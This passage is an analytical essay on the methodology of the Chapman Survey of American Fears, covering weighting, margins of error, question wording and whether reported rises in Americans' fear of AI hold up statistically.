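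The completion rate covers only panel members who were invited to the survey. The cumulative response rate, which also accounts for people who never joined the panel when SSRS first approached them, was 2 percent. Rapoport and Berta (2019) give the calculation for Wave 6 in *Methodology Report*. About 5 percent of people responded to the telephone poll that SSRS then used for recruiting, 21 percent of those agreed to join the panel, and 53 percent of the members invited to Chapman's survey completed it. Multiplying these rates gives 0.56 percent, which Rapoport and Berta round up to 1 percent. But most members had joined in earlier years, when 7 or 8 percent responded to the poll and about 45 percent of those agreed to join, so the rate for a typical respondent was closer to 2 percent.

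A survey with a low response rate can still be accurate, but it depends heavily on weighting. SSRS chooses at random whom to invite, and people then decide whether to take part. The weighted estimates should be accurate if people who refuse have much the same fears as otherwise similar people who accept. That is doubtful for some technology items. Someone who is very afraid of companies tracking personal data has an obvious reason not to join a panel whose operator keeps a profile of every member. The survey may therefore understate fear of tracking, but Chapman's data can't show whether it does, because they include no answers from people who refused.

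### How the weighting works

SSRS first corrects for unequal chances of selection. It recruits one adult per address, so someone in a household of four adults is a quarter as likely to be chosen as an adult who lives alone, and their answers are given more weight. SSRS also adjusts for differences in how many people joined and stayed on the panel.

The next adjustment is for people without internet access. The panel includes some of them, along with people who have access but won't take surveys online, and SSRS can interview both groups by phone. Chapman's survey ran only online, so SSRS identifies the demographic traits, attitudes and habits typical of its phone members and gives extra weight to online members who resemble them.

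The last main step is raking. SSRS adjusts the weights until the sample matches the adult population on one characteristic, moves on to the next, and repeats the cycle until the sample matches on all of them at once. In 2025 the characteristics included age, sex, education, race, region, party, religion, voter registration and frequency of internet use. SSRS then capped the most extreme weights so that no respondent had too much influence.

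Chapman University's *What are Americans really afraid of?* (2025) describes the sample as mirroring the demographic characteristics of the US Census. This is fair for the weighted sample, but a sample that matches the country on age and education can still differ from it in attitudes to technology.

### The margin of error

When some respondents count for more than others, the estimates become less precise, as if fewer people had answered. The design effect measures this loss. SSRS calculates it from the weights, w, of all n respondents:

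design effect = n × Σw² / (Σw)²

The design effect is 1 if everyone has the same weight, and 1.25 if half the respondents have a weight of 0.5 and the other half 1.5. For Wave 11 it was 1.35, so the sample of 1,015 respondents was about as precise as an unweighted random sample of about 752 people.

The margin of error at 95 percent confidence is then:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(design effect × p × (1 − p) / n)

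Here p is the fear percentage written as a fraction. Pollsters usually publish the margin for p = 0.5, where it is largest. For Wave 11 that gives 1.96 × √(1.35 × 0.25 / 1,015) = 0.0357, or 3.6 points, which matches the published figure. Without the design effect it would have been 3.1 points. The margin is also smaller for less common fears, such as technology that people don't understand (25.9 percent), where it was about 3.1 points even with the design effect.

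The margin of error covers only chance in who was sampled, not errors from people refusing to take part or misreading a question. A change between two waves has a larger margin than either wave alone.

### Firms, dates and sample sizes

The table combines several methods reports with Chapman's own descriptions. The figures for Wave 3 come from GfK (2016); those for Wave 4 from Rapoport, Leiby-Clark and Czyzewicz's *Methodology Report* (2017); those for Wave 5 from Chapman University; those for Wave 8 from Rapoport and Kline's *Methodology Report* (2022); and those for Wave 10 from Rapoport and colleagues. The sample size and month for Wave 12 come from カラパイア. A dash marks a missing figure.

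| Wave | Firm | Field dates | Respondents | Design effect | Margin of error, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2014) | GfK | April | more than 1,500 | — | — |
| 2 (2015) | GfK | May 16–25 | 1,541 | — | — |
| 3 (2016) | GfK | May 5–18 | 1,511 | 1.14 | 2.7 (from the formula) |
| 4 (2017) | SSRS | June 28–July 7 | 1,207 | — | 3.6 |
| 5 (2018) | SSRS | June 25–July 10 | 1,190 | — | 3.9 |
| 6 (2019) | SSRS | August 7–26 | 1,219 | 1.86 | 3.8 |
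| 7 (2021) | SSRS | January | — | — | — |
| 8 (2022) | SSRS | April 5–15 | 1,020 | 1.73 | 4.0 |
| 9 (2023) | SSRS | — | — | — | — |
| 10 (2024) | SSRS | March 21–April 1 | 1,008 | 1.69 | 4.0 |
| 11 (2025) | SSRS | March 24–April 8 | 1,015 | 1.35 | 3.6 |
| 12 (2026) | probably SSRS | April | 1,221 | — | — |

Some of these dates differ from those in Chapman's announcements. Chapman dated the 2016 interviews to April, but GfK ran only a pre-test then and did the main fieldwork in May. Chapman also dated the 2015 interviews to April, but they took place in the second half of May. Wave 6 ran in August 2019, although Sheth gives July.

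The early waves were much more precise. After allowing for the design effect, Wave 3 was as precise as an unweighted sample of about 1,320 people, and Wave 10 as precise as one of about 600. Wave 11 was more precise than Wave 10 with almost the same number of respondents, probably because SSRS changed how it selected panel members. In 2025 it was more likely to invite members with high panel weights, who belong to groups that the panel underrepresents. More of them took part, so SSRS needed less weighting to correct for their underrepresentation.

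If Wave 12 had a design effect within the range of the earlier SSRS waves, its margin of error was between 3.3 and 3.8 points, which would make the order of the top ten fears even less certain.

### The switch from GfK to SSRS

GfK recruited its panel by address and gave households without internet access a device and a free connection. Chapman University described the same arrangement for Wave 1, with laptops as the devices. So people who had been offline could answer the first three waves.

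The first SSRS waves drew on panel members recruited from a national telephone poll. About 85 percent of the poll's respondents had internet access, and SSRS invited only those people to join the panel. It began recruiting by address in July 2019. The address-based panel includes people who are offline, but they take surveys by phone and so can't take part in Chapman's.

If people without internet access are more afraid of technology than the online people who stand in for them, the switch in 2017 would have lowered the technology figures by a fairly small amount. If 15 percent of adults were offline and the two groups differed by 20 points, the estimate would be 3 points too low. With 10 percent offline, roughly the national share that Rapoport and Berta cite for 2019, it would be 2 points too low.

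The technology figures rose steeply between 2016 and 2018, but so did most others. According to Chapman University's lists, fear of loved ones dying went from 38.1 to 56.4 percent and fear of air pollution from 20.7 to 55.1 percent. News seems unlikely to have made so many more people afraid of losing a loved one, so the new panel is a likely cause of the increases.

The panel probably isn't the whole explanation, though. The top-ten cut-off rose by 9.4 points between 2016 and 2017, when the firm changed, and by another 8.0 points between 2017 and 2018, when the firm and its recruiting method stayed the same. Separating the effect of the panel from that of the year would have required both firms to run the same questionnaire at the same time.

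Stricter quality checks can't explain the rise either. GfK kept all 1,511 people who completed Wave 3, while SSRS removed 100 of the 1,307 who completed Wave 4. Someone who clicks at random will choose "afraid" or "very afraid" about half the time, which raises any fear percentage that would otherwise be below 50. Removing such people should therefore have lowered most of the figures.

The workforce item's ten-point rise between 2019 and 2024 could partly reflect the move to address-based recruitment, as well as the change of wording from "computers" to "AI". By 2022, SSRS had also added party, religion, voter registration and internet use to the characteristics it weights by. A researcher with the data could check the effect of the weighting by reweighting the 2024 answers by roughly the 2019 characteristics. The effect of the recruitment is harder to isolate, but the cyber-terrorism and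 tracking items fell slightly over the same period, so the new panel doesn't seem to have raised technology fears in general.

### A web survey about technology

Chapman has used web questionnaires since Wave 1, so a switch between phone and web can't explain any of the rise in technology fears. The lack of phone interviews could still bias the figures in every wave. To adjust for people who are offline, SSRS has to assume that they have the same fears as online people who resemble them in other ways. That assumption is reasonable for a fear of sharks but less convincing for a fear of AI, because being offline may itself reflect how a person feels about technology. The direction of the error is also uncertain, since someone who avoids the internet might be alarmed by AI or might hardly think about it.

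The 2016 data (Wave 3) allow a partial check because GfK recorded whether each household had internet access. A researcher could compare technology fears in households with and without it, but the data are ten years old and include no item on AI. For the current survey, SSRS could ask its phone members the technology questions, although people may answer an interviewer differently than they would answer online.

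Offering the survey only in English raises a similar problem. Weighting by race and ethnicity makes the Hispanic adults who answer in English represent all Hispanic adults, but it can't show whether those who would answer only in Spanish have the same fears.

Panel members may also be unusual among internet users. In 2017, SSRS asked them to complete one or two surveys a month. About 45 percent of respondents took that year's Chapman survey on a mobile phone, and in 2022, 62 percent used a smartphone. People who regularly fill in questionnaires on their phones are probably less likely than average to fear technology they don't understand. Their fear of AI could be higher or lower than average, because people who spend more time online may find AI more familiar but also see more alarming news about it.

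Weighting by frequency of internet use corrects for part of this, but SSRS doesn't weight by how much people use AI. The 2025 data file includes each respondent's internet use, so anyone with the file can check whether people who go online less often are more afraid of AI at work. If the difference is small, familiarity with the internet probably has little effect on answers to that item.

### Timing and the news

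Each survey with known dates was open for 10 to 20 days, so a single news event could affect an entire wave. ChatGPT was released between Waves 8 and 9, so their fear percentages for the workforce item would be the closest available before-and-after comparison, but the wording may have changed.

The survey also moved from spring to summer in 2017, the year SSRS took over, so the data can't separate the effects of the two changes. Waves 10, 11 and 12 are much better matched, since all three took place between late March and the end of April.

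Within a wave, a researcher could in principle compare people who answered before a major AI announcement with those who answered after it. The 2016 file would allow this because GfK recorded when each person started and finished. The 2025 variables from SSRS include each interview's length but not its date. SSRS presumably has the dates, so Chapman could ask for them in future waves.

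## How wording, answer options and the list of fears move the figures

When both years are calculated the same way, fear of unemployment barely changed between 2024 and 2025, and fear of college debt, if anything, fell. Chapman University's comparison shows large rises in both because it calculated the figures for the two years differently. Choices about wording and which fears to list also affect the AI figures.

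### A rise that came from arithmetic

Respondents could answer "Doesn't apply to me" to the items on unemployment and college debt in both 2024 and 2025. Chapman University's *Survey of American Fears Methods Report 2024* (2024) lists the same option for not being able to pay the rent or mortgage. In 2024, 297 of 1,008 weighted respondents chose it for unemployment and 535 for college debt.

The team included those people in the total in 2024, which had the same effect as counting them as not afraid, and left them out in 2025. Rapoport and colleagues give the 2025 frequencies, so readers can calculate the figures for both waves with or without them.

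In 2024, 303 people were afraid or very afraid of unemployment. They made up 30.1 percent of all 1,008 respondents, but 42.6 percent of the 711 to whom the question applied. In 2025 the number was 328, which is 32.3 percent of all 1,015 respondents and about 44.6 percent of the 734 to whom the question applied. Chapman compares the 2024 percentage of all respondents with the 2025 percentage of those to whom the question applied.

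| Item | Published change | All respondents, both years | Only those to whom it applied, both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being unemployed | 30.1 to 44.6 (+14.5) | 30.1 to 32.3 (+2.2) | 42.6 to 44.6 (+2.0) |
| Unpaid college debt | 22.2 to 43.1 (+20.9) | 22.2 to 19.4 (−2.8) | 47.1 to 43.1 (−4.0) |
| Paying rent or mortgage | 37.8 to 44.9 (+7.1) | 37.8 to 37.9 (+0.1) | 44.6 to 44.9 (+0.3) |

All the changes in the last two columns are small enough to be due to chance. The published comparison shows the largest increase for fear of college debt, but that fear actually decreased slightly.

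The size of the distortion depends only on how many people the item doesn't apply to. If d is the share who choose that answer, then:

percentage among those to whom it applies = percentage of all respondents / (1 − d)

For unemployment in 2025, d was 0.277, so leaving out that share of respondents multiplied the figure by 1.38. For college debt, d was 0.551, so leaving them out more than doubled the figure.

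The share of all adults who fear college debt is useful for describing the country, and the share of people with a debt in the family who fear it is useful for describing debtors. But ranking the two kinds of percentage in one list is a problem. College debt ranked 31st of 67 in 2025, and would have ranked 60th if the team had calculated it as a share of all adults, as it did for cyber-terrorism and sharks. The college debt percentage is also based on about 456 people, so its margin of error is roughly 5.3 points instead of the 3.6 published for the whole survey.

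None of this affected the AI item's rank, because all the recalculated items still ranked below it.

Simple mistakes can also change a figure. Chapman lists fear of becoming seriously ill at 42 percent for 2024, but the frequencies for that year add up to 43.5 percent, so the comparison shows a fall of 0.8 points instead of 2.3.

### Where the line between afraid and not afraid falls

Three of the four answers express some degree of fear, and the fourth expresses none. There is no neutral or "don't know" option, so people who have never thought about a subject must choose a level of fear, say they have none, or skip the question. In 2025, only one weighted respondent skipped the item on AI replacing people in the workforce.

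If Chapman also counted the "slightly afraid" answers, the 2025 figure for AI at work would be 78.8 percent instead of 49.2.

A poll that asks about "concern" probably picks up many of the people whom Chapman counts as only slightly afraid. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 percent of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, far above any AI figure in the Chapman survey. But the two polls ask about different feelings and different harms, so the gap can't show that Americans fear extinction more than damage to politics.

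### A fear that is not on the list

Respondents in 2025 rated a fixed list of fears and could not add their own. The ranked results therefore leave out any fear the team didn't ask about, however common it is.

The list had 79 items in 2016, 95 in 2018, 85 in 2024 and 67 in 2025, and only one item in each of those waves was about computers or AI. In 2026, five items were about AI. The total for 2026 does not appear in the news coverage, but it would be 71 if the team added the four new AI items to the 2025 list and changed nothing else. Chapman University's web page for the survey still mentions "more than 90 fears and related behaviors", well above the 67 fears listed in 2025.

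Removing items from the list improves a fear's rank only if some of them ranked above it. Between 2024 and 2025 the survey team dropped 21 items and added three. Most of the dropped items were either fears that few people reported, such as blood and ghosts, or crimes, such as stalking and kidnapping.

The AI workforce item rose from 24th to 17th that year. Only one of the 21 dropped items had ranked above it, the outcome of the next presidential election, which 51.7 percent feared in 2024. The shorter list therefore accounts for one of the seven places. The AI item gained the other six by passing Iran using nuclear weapons, civil unrest, the collapse of the electrical grid, medical bills, climate change and air pollution, which all stayed on the list.

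The change to the list mattered much more in 2026. Both AI fears in the top ten were new items. The older workforce item ranked somewhere from 20th to 25th, below at least three of the new AI items. If the team had reused the 2025 list and people had given the same answers, the workforce item would have ranked between 17th and 22nd, compared with 17th in 2025. No AI fear would have been in the top ten, and AI would not have appeared to climb the list.

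This doesn't make the new results wrong. It means that AI's arrival in the top ten was the result of asking new questions.

### Several items on one subject

A subject covered by several survey items has more chances to reach the top ten, and war is the clearest example. Six of the top ten fears of 2024 were about war or terrorism. In Chapman University's *Chapman Survey of American Fears 2024 Key Findings* (2024), Bader attributed this to recent world events. Those events may well have raised the fears, but the questionnaire also had separate items for Russia, North Korea and Iran using nuclear weapons, which 55.8, 55.0 and 52.3 percent feared.

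Those percentages are so close that many respondents were probably reacting to nuclear weapons in general. If the team had asked only one question about a hostile country using them, the subject would have taken one place in the top ten instead of two, and pollution of drinking water would have moved up from 11th to 10th, even though people's fears were the same.

Having more items on the list could raise a subject's chance of reaching the top ten. If the top ten were drawn at random from a list of 67 items, a subject with one item would have a 15 percent chance of appearing there. With five items, the chance of at least one appearing would be 1 − (57/67)⁵, or about 55 percent, if each item's result were independent of the others.

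A person who fears one harm from AI is likely to fear others, so the real advantage of having five items is smaller than it would be if the answers were independent. At the extreme, if each person gave the same answer to all five, the subject would be no more likely to appear than with one item, but it would take five places whenever it did. On average, more items still bring more places.

However, adding fears to the list does not make respondents afraid of them. The 2015 survey had four items on robots and AI, and the highest ranked 25th. Two AI items reached the top ten in 2026, which required about half of respondents to say they were afraid.

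The percentages for separate items also don't show how many people fear AI at all. At least 51.9 percent feared one or more of the five harms, because that many feared harm to the political process. The share could be much higher if different people fear different harms, or only slightly higher if the same people fear them all. Anyone with the individual answers could calculate this share, which would be a better measure of how widespread fear of AI is than the rank of any one item.

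### Naming the harm

Existing unease about politics could account for much of the response to "AI harming the political process". In their 2024 findings, the Chapman researchers reported that most people in every category they examined, including race, education, income, ideology and party, feared corrupt officials. They concluded that this fear contributes to distrust of "the political process and American institutions". The 2026 AI item also refers to "the political process", and linking AI to a worry shared across party lines could have helped the item get above 50 percent.

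The word "harming" matters as well. Respondents rate how much a described harm frightens them, not whether they expect AI to affect politics for better or worse. They could reasonably answer "afraid" whether they think the harm is unlikely but serious or certain but modest.

Economic collapse and AI harming the economy scored almost the same, but the published percentages can't show how much the mention of AI adds. The survey's other results show that people don't follow strict logic, under which a broad danger would always score at least as high as one particular form of it. Cyber-terrorism is a kind of terrorism, but in 2024 58.3 percent feared it, while 52.7 percent feared a terrorist attack. A specific fear can score higher than the general one when its wording brings a vivid example to mind.

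The same pattern is weaker for natural disasters. In 2024, 36.3 percent feared "a devastating natural disaster where I live", while 34.7 percent feared a devastating tornado, and the figures for a drought, a wildfire and a flood were each between 31 and 35 percent. The general item was only 1.6 points ahead of tornadoes, though one would expect it to be well ahead of every specific item, because the people who fear tornadoes in Oklahoma are mostly not the people who fear wildfires in California. The phrase "where I live" may have lowered the general figure, since people can fear tornadoes without living near them. A general phrase may also bring fewer dangers to mind than a list does.

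The 2015 results fit this explanation, since fewer respondents feared "artificial intelligence", which names no harm, than "robots replacing workforce". If Chapman had asked only about "artificial intelligence" in 2026, the figure might have been well below 51.9 percent, even with the same respondents holding the same views.

### Danger to everyone and danger to oneself

Several pairs of survey items describe nearly the same danger, once as something that happens in the world and once as something that happens to the respondent. The same respondents rated both items, so differing samples can't explain a difference within a pair.

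| Danger in general or to others | 2024 | 2025 | Danger to the respondent | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist attack | 52.7 | 49.9 | Being the victim of terrorism | 43.3 | 42.0 |
| Global warming and climate change | 47.7 | 48.8 | Climate change impacting where I live | 38.4 | 41.5 |
| People I love dying | 57.8 | 55.3 | Dying | 31.6 | 28.6 |

In all three pairs and in both years, fewer people feared the danger to themselves. The gap was between seven and ten points for terrorism and climate change, more than chance would easily produce. It was about 26 points for death, but losing someone is a different misfortune from dying, so that pair is weaker evidence about the effect of wording.

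The difference matters for AI because every AI item in the survey is about other people or society, not the respondent's own job, vote or marriage. Such items tend to rank high. In the 2026 top ten, only government tracking of personal data is plausibly about the respondent, and even that item doesn't specify whose data.

As a rough guess, an item on losing one's own job to AI would have scored a little over 40 percent in 2025, instead of 49.2, if it followed the pattern for climate change and terrorism. People without jobs would lower the figure further, unless the team gave them a "Doesn't apply to me" option and left them out of the percentage.

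These pairs are weaker evidence than an experiment. Each respondent saw both phrases and could have answered the second with the first in mind. The terrorism items were also in different grids, one about world events and one about crimes, so the surrounding items may have affected the answers.

### The order of the questions

SSRS shuffles the rows of the technology grid. In some other grids, the software keeps related items together, such as the three on nuclear weapons, and shuffles them as a group. It also varies which of two long grids comes first, the one on natural disasters or the one on war and other upheavals.

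Shuffling the items in a grid spreads the influence of one item on the next evenly across them, but doesn't remove it.

Most of the grids appear in a fixed order. In both 2024 and 2025, the questionnaire started with religion, politics and news habits, then covered illness and death, pollution, and money and health before technology. Respondents rated their fears of unemployment, debt and unpaid rent just before they came to AI replacing people in the workforce. Thinking about losing a paycheck could make the AI item more frightening or make AI seem like a distant problem by comparison. Since the order was the same in both years, it can't explain the small rise between them.

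In 2025 only the workforce item mentioned AI, so respondents who were uneasy about AI in general could express it only there. In 2026 they could express it in five items. Some people may have rated the workforce item higher in 2025 than their worry about jobs alone would justify, then answered more precisely in 2026. This could account for part of the item's fall, but most other fears also fell that year, so the fall can be explained without it.

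The opposite effect is also possible if the five AI items shared a grid, because anyone who gave the same answer all the way down would raise or lower the figures for all five together.

### How the team could test the labels

A proper test of wording randomly assigns each half of the sample a different version of the question, so that any difference in answers beyond chance must come from the wording. Chapman already has the means to do this, because in the 2025 survey SSRS randomly assigned half of the respondents to a question about whether political violence is sometimes acceptable and the other half to one about their own willingness to damage property.

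The fear items in 2024 and 2025 had no such split, so the effect of changing "computers" to "AI" can't be measured. Rapoport and colleagues warn that questionnaire wording can add error beyond the margin of error, but the survey gives no estimate of how much.

The calculation for a split is straightforward. With 1,015 respondents divided in half and a design effect of 1.35, the margin of error for the difference between the halves is:

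1.96 × √(1.35 × 0.25 × (1/508 + 1/507)) = 0.071, or about 7 points

A split between "computers" and "AI" would therefore show whether the new label accounts for all or most of the ten-point rise between 2019 and 2024, but it would probably miss an effect of three or four points. Dividing the sample three ways, between "AI", "robots" and "automation", would raise the margin of error to almost 9 points for each comparison, so the team would do better to repeat a two-way split over several waves and combine the results.

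The same method could separate fear of AI from unease about politics. Half of the respondents could rate "AI harming the political process" and the other half "social media harming the political process". If the two scored about the same, the 2026 figure would mostly measure unease about politics. If AI scored ten points higher, the fear would have much more to do with AI itself.

### The case for new items

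A survey that never changed its questions would be easy to compare across years, but it would gradually become outdated. If Chapman had frozen its list in 2016, it would have no item that mentions AI, and respondents would still be rating their fear of "computers" when most of the debate is about chatbots. In 2024 the survey asked about catching the coronavirus, an item nobody could have written in 2019. That year 20.5 percent were afraid of it, and the survey dropped the item in 2025. The 2024 election item also measured a real concern that a permanent list would have missed.

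New items also don't rise to the top just because they are new. The three that Chapman added in 2025, on disability and homelessness, ranked 32nd, 63rd and 67th, which was last. By comparison, third and seventh place for new AI items is notable. About half of American adults say they are afraid of these harms when asked, which Chapman could not have learned from its workforce item alone.

The team could keep both advantages by publishing two rankings, one of every item in the current wave and one of only the items repeated from the previous wave. In 2026, the first would have had two AI fears in its top ten and the second none.

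## Comparing the same fears from year to year

Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) is the radio segment quoted earlier, under its second title. Showing that fear is increasing requires a question that Chapman asked in more than one year, and the workforce item is the only AI item in the 2026 survey that qualifies. The percentage of respondents who reported this fear rose between 2024 and 2025 by an amount small enough to be due to chance, then fell in 2026. Most of the other leading fears also fell in 2026, which made the top ten easier to enter.

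### The small rise from 2024 to 2025

In Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 10* (2024), 46.8 percent feared AI replacing people in the workforce. A year later the figure was 49.2. The margin of error for the change combines the sampling error of both waves. With d as the design effect and the subscripts marking the two waves:

margin for the change = 1.96 × √(d₁p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + d₂p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

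For Waves 10 and 11 the margin is 5.4 points, more than twice the rise of 2.4. The true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 7.8. Even if opinion had not changed, two samples like these would differ by 2.4 points or more about 38 percent of the time.

This doesn't show that opinion stayed the same, because samples of this size would miss a real rise of five points slightly more than half the time.

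The AI item's 2.4-point rise from 2024 to 2025 was slightly smaller than the average change in the other fears. The two lists have 60 other items in common, leaving out the three whose calculation changed, and those percentages moved by an average of 2.9 points, up or down. Twenty-two of them rose by more than 2.4 points. In Chapman University's comparison of the two waves, fear of public speaking rose by 4.7 points, needles by 4.5 and flying by 2.7.

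The rise in fear of needles is slightly larger than its margin of 3.9 points. That isn't surprising, because about three items out of 60 should exceed their margins by chance. Anyone who treats the AI figure as a sign of changing opinion would have to be more confident that opinion about needles has changed too.

### Larger rises before 2024

The same formula works for the earlier waves, although the item referred to computers in those waves. The design effect for 2018 has to be calculated from the published margin of error.

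| Waves | Change in the workforce item, points | Margin for the change | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2018 | +14.1 | 4.1 | New polling firm |
| 2018 to 2019 | +6.1 | 5.2 | Same firm and wording |
| 2019 to 2024 | +10.0 | 5.4 | "Computers" became "AI"; new panel recruitment |
| 2024 to 2025 | +2.4 | 5.4 | Same firm and wording |
| 2025 to 2026 | −1.9 or a larger fall | about 5 | Four new AI items |

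The first three rises are too large to be due to chance, but two of them coincide with changes to the survey. The rise from 2018 to 2019 is the clearest evidence that fear of machines replacing workers really grew.

Even that rise may have had little to do with work. Between the same two waves, fear of corporate tracking rose by 6.1 points and fear of cyber-terrorism by 6.7. Americans may have become more uneasy about technology in general that year, or the 2019 sample may have happened to include more people who were uneasy about it.

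### The workforce item in 2026

The news coverage doesn't include the exact 2026 percentage, but it was at most 47.3%. The wording is probably the same as in 2025, but Marketplace only paraphrases it.

A fall from 49.2 to 47.3 percent would be well within the margin of error, which is between 4.8 and 5.2 points depending on the 2026 design effect. The 2026 figure would have to be below about 44 percent for the fall to be larger than chance would likely produce.

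The workforce item ranked somewhere from 20th to 25th in 2026. Fears in those places were 4.4 to 7.5 points below the cut-off in 2025 and 4.6 to 6.6 points below it in 2024. Similar gaps in 2026 would put the workforce item at roughly 40 to 43 percent, a fall of six to nine points in one year.

This is a rough estimate. If the 2026 fears were bunched more closely together, the item could have been at 45 or 46 percent, and the fall could be due to chance. The exact percentage would show whether the fall is real, but the item's rank rules out a rise since 2025.

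### Which other fears fell

The table shows nine fears across the four most recent waves that have figures. Most of the 2022 percentages come from Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 8* (2022). A dash marks a missing figure.

| Fear, percent | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Change from 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-terrorism | 49.3 | 58.3 | 55.9 | 47.3 or lower | −8.6 or a larger fall |
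| Corrupt government officials | 62.1 | 65.2 | 69.1 | 61.1 | −8.0 |
| Economic or financial collapse | 53.7 | 51.4 | 58.2 | 50.6 | −7.6 |
| People I love becoming seriously ill | 60.2 | 58.4 | 58.9 | 51.8 | −7.1 |
| People I love dying | 58.1 | 57.8 | 55.3 | 50.6 | −4.7 |
| Biological warfare | 51.5 | 52.5 | 52.3 | 48.2 | −4.1 |
| Government tracking of personal data | — | 47.9 | 52.7 | 48.9 | −3.8 |
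| Terrorist attack | — | 52.7 | 49.9 | 47.3 | −2.6 |
| US becoming involved in another world war | 56.0 | 55.0 | 55.3 | 58.0 | +2.7 |

With a margin of about five points, the first four falls are too large to put down to chance, though chance could explain the other changes. The decline also extended beyond these nine fears. In 2025, 21 fears were above 47.3 percent. Only the world war item was above that level in 2026, so the other 20 fell, apart from any that the team dropped from the questionnaire.

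The starting year matters for some of these fears. Fear of corrupt officials was unusually high in 2025, then fell 8.0 points, to about its 2022 level. Fear of economic collapse rose 6.8 points in 2025 and then lost all of that gain, so it hardly changed between 2024 and 2026.

The drop in fear of a loved one becoming seriously ill is harder to explain. This fear stayed between 58 and 61 percent in 2022, 2024 and 2025, then fell by 7.1 points. No obvious event would have made so many Americans less worried about their relatives' health. A change in the survey, such as a different mix of respondents or a different order of questions, seems at least as likely as a real decline in fear. If such a change made people less inclined to choose "afraid", it probably lowered the AI figures too.

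The many declines also aren't independent evidence, because each year's respondents rated every item. If the 2025 sample happened to include more anxious people than the 2026 sample, most of the percentages would have fallen together without any change in the country's fears.

Tangermann quotes Kranjac as saying that not every fear declined. If that remark was about percentages rather than ranks, almost all of the fears that rose must have been at 47.3 percent or lower in 2025. The most common fears would then have become less common while some of the rarer ones spread, which is different from a general drop in anxiety.

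In 2018, 2019, 2022 and 2024, more than half of Americans reported each of the year's ten leading fears, so the 2024 result wasn't a sign of a new increase. In Popular Science's *Corrupt government officials, illness among the biggest fears of 2024* (2024), Bader took that result as evidence that Americans were becoming "more afraid in general, about everything." In 2026, only six of the ten leading fears were above 50 percent.

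### The top-ten cut-off and two substitutions

The top-ten cut-off was 47.3 percent in 2026, the lowest since 2017. Among the waves from 2018 to 2025 with a known figure, the lowest cut-off was 51.5 percent in 2022, when biological warfare ranked tenth in Chapman University's list. The cut-off was 55.7 percent in 2019, 52.5 percent in 2024 and 52.7 percent in 2025.

Swapping percentages between the 2025 and 2026 lists shows how much this mattered:

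- **The new AI items in the 2025 list.** At 51.9 percent, AI harming the political process would have ranked 13th, 0.8 points below the cut-off. AI harming the economy, at 49.7 percent, would have ranked 18th, 3.0 points below it.
- **The 2025 workforce figure in the 2026 list.** At 49.2 percent, AI replacing people in the workforce would have ranked eighth, instead of the 17th place it had in 2025. Without the new AI items, it would have ranked sixth.

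The second swap is more informative because it involves a question that Chapman asked in both years. An AI fear could have entered the top ten in 2026 even if no more people were afraid of it than before.

The first swap is less decisive for the politics item. The item missed the 2025 top ten by 0.8 points, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance, so a different sample of the same population could have put it on the list. It would also have placed tenth on the 2022 list.

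### Whether rank says more than level

These substitutions assume that 51.9 percent represents the same amount of fear in both years. If the 2026 respondents were less willing to call themselves afraid, whether because of the sample, the questionnaire or the national mood, the comparison understates fear of AI. In that case, third place among the fears would be a more meaningful result than the percentage.

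One way to allow for this is to compare the AI items with a fixed group of fears. The eight older items in the 2026 top ten averaged 56.5 percent in 2025 and 52.1 percent in 2026, a fall of 4.4 points. Adding 4.4 points to the new AI items gives 56.3 percent for politics and 54.1 percent for the economy, which would have ranked fourth and ninth in 2025. The adjustment may be too small, because it leaves out cyber-terrorism and other fears that fell far enough to leave the top ten.

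The relative reading therefore supports the view that AI is now among the most widely shared American fears, but not that this is new, since by this estimate both items would have made the 2025 top ten.

Chapman asked about the workforce item in both years, which allows a direct comparison. Excluding the four new AI items, it ranked no higher than it had in 2025, when it was 17th.

Comparing the workforce item with the eight older items gives a similar result. It was 8.3 points below their average in 2024 and 7.3 points below in 2025. To keep the same gap in 2026, it would have needed 44.8 percent, but the estimate from its rank is 40 to 43 percent. Fear of AI at work probably fell slightly relative to other fears, or at most kept pace with them.

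Fear of AI in politics may still have risen sharply while fear of AI at work fell. The two harms are different, and 2026 was a midterm election year. Without a 2025 figure for the politics item, Chapman's data can't confirm this or rule it out.

The fears fell by different amounts, from 2.6 points to at least 8.6, which makes rank a less reliable guide to how each one changed. Fear of a terrorist attack fell the least of any fear in the table, so it rose from 15th place to 10th. The increase in fear of terrorism that Bader describes in Ayhan's translation therefore appears to be only a rise in rank.

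### AI and a loved one's illness

Testing the 0.1-point gap behind Tangermann's headline requires a different formula, because the same people rated both items. Anyone who fears both harms, or neither, adds nothing to the difference. If b is the share who fear only the AI harm and c the share who fear only the illness, then:

margin for the gap = 1.96 × √(d × (b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

Chapman's published totals don't include b and c, but the margin can be estimated by assuming how many respondents have exactly one of the two fears. If the fears were unrelated, about half of the respondents would have exactly one, and the margin would be between 4.6 and 5.4 points. If three in ten had exactly one, the margin would be between 3.6 and 4.2 points.

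The margin of error is smallest, at about 0.2 points, if nobody fears only the illness and 0.1 percent of people fear only the AI harm. That is still twice the size of the gap, so no pattern of answers could make a lead of 0.1 points statistically significant, and the two fears are best described as tied.

The known change behind the headline tie is that fewer people said they feared a loved one's illness, which makes the tie less notable than if fear of AI had risen to meet fear of illness. If fear of a loved one's illness had stayed at its 2025 level of 58.9 percent, it would have been 7.0 points ahead of the AI item.

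Even a large lead for AI would have shown only that more people fear it than fear anything else, not that they fear it most intensely. The blog Joyful Public Speaking (2025) drew this distinction a year earlier.

Marketplace also reported that Americans fear AI's effects on politics or the economy more than cyber-terrorism, climate change or not having enough money for the future. These three comparisons have more support in the 2026 figures, since each of the three fears was at 47.3 percent or lower. But the comparisons with cyber-terrorism and not having enough money also depend on how far those fears fell. In Chapman University's 2025 list, they were at 55.9 and 52.4 percent, both higher than either AI item in 2026. Only climate change, at 48.8 percent in 2025, was already below the level that both AI items reached a year later, and it was just 0.9 points below the 2026 figure for AI harming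 the economy.

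## Who is more afraid of AI

In 2026, 46 percent of people who used AI at least once a week feared it would harm the political process, compared with 55 percent of people who never used it, according to カラパイア and Madata.GR. Using AI might make people less afraid, but frequent users and non-users probably differ in many other ways too.

### How firm the nine-point gap is

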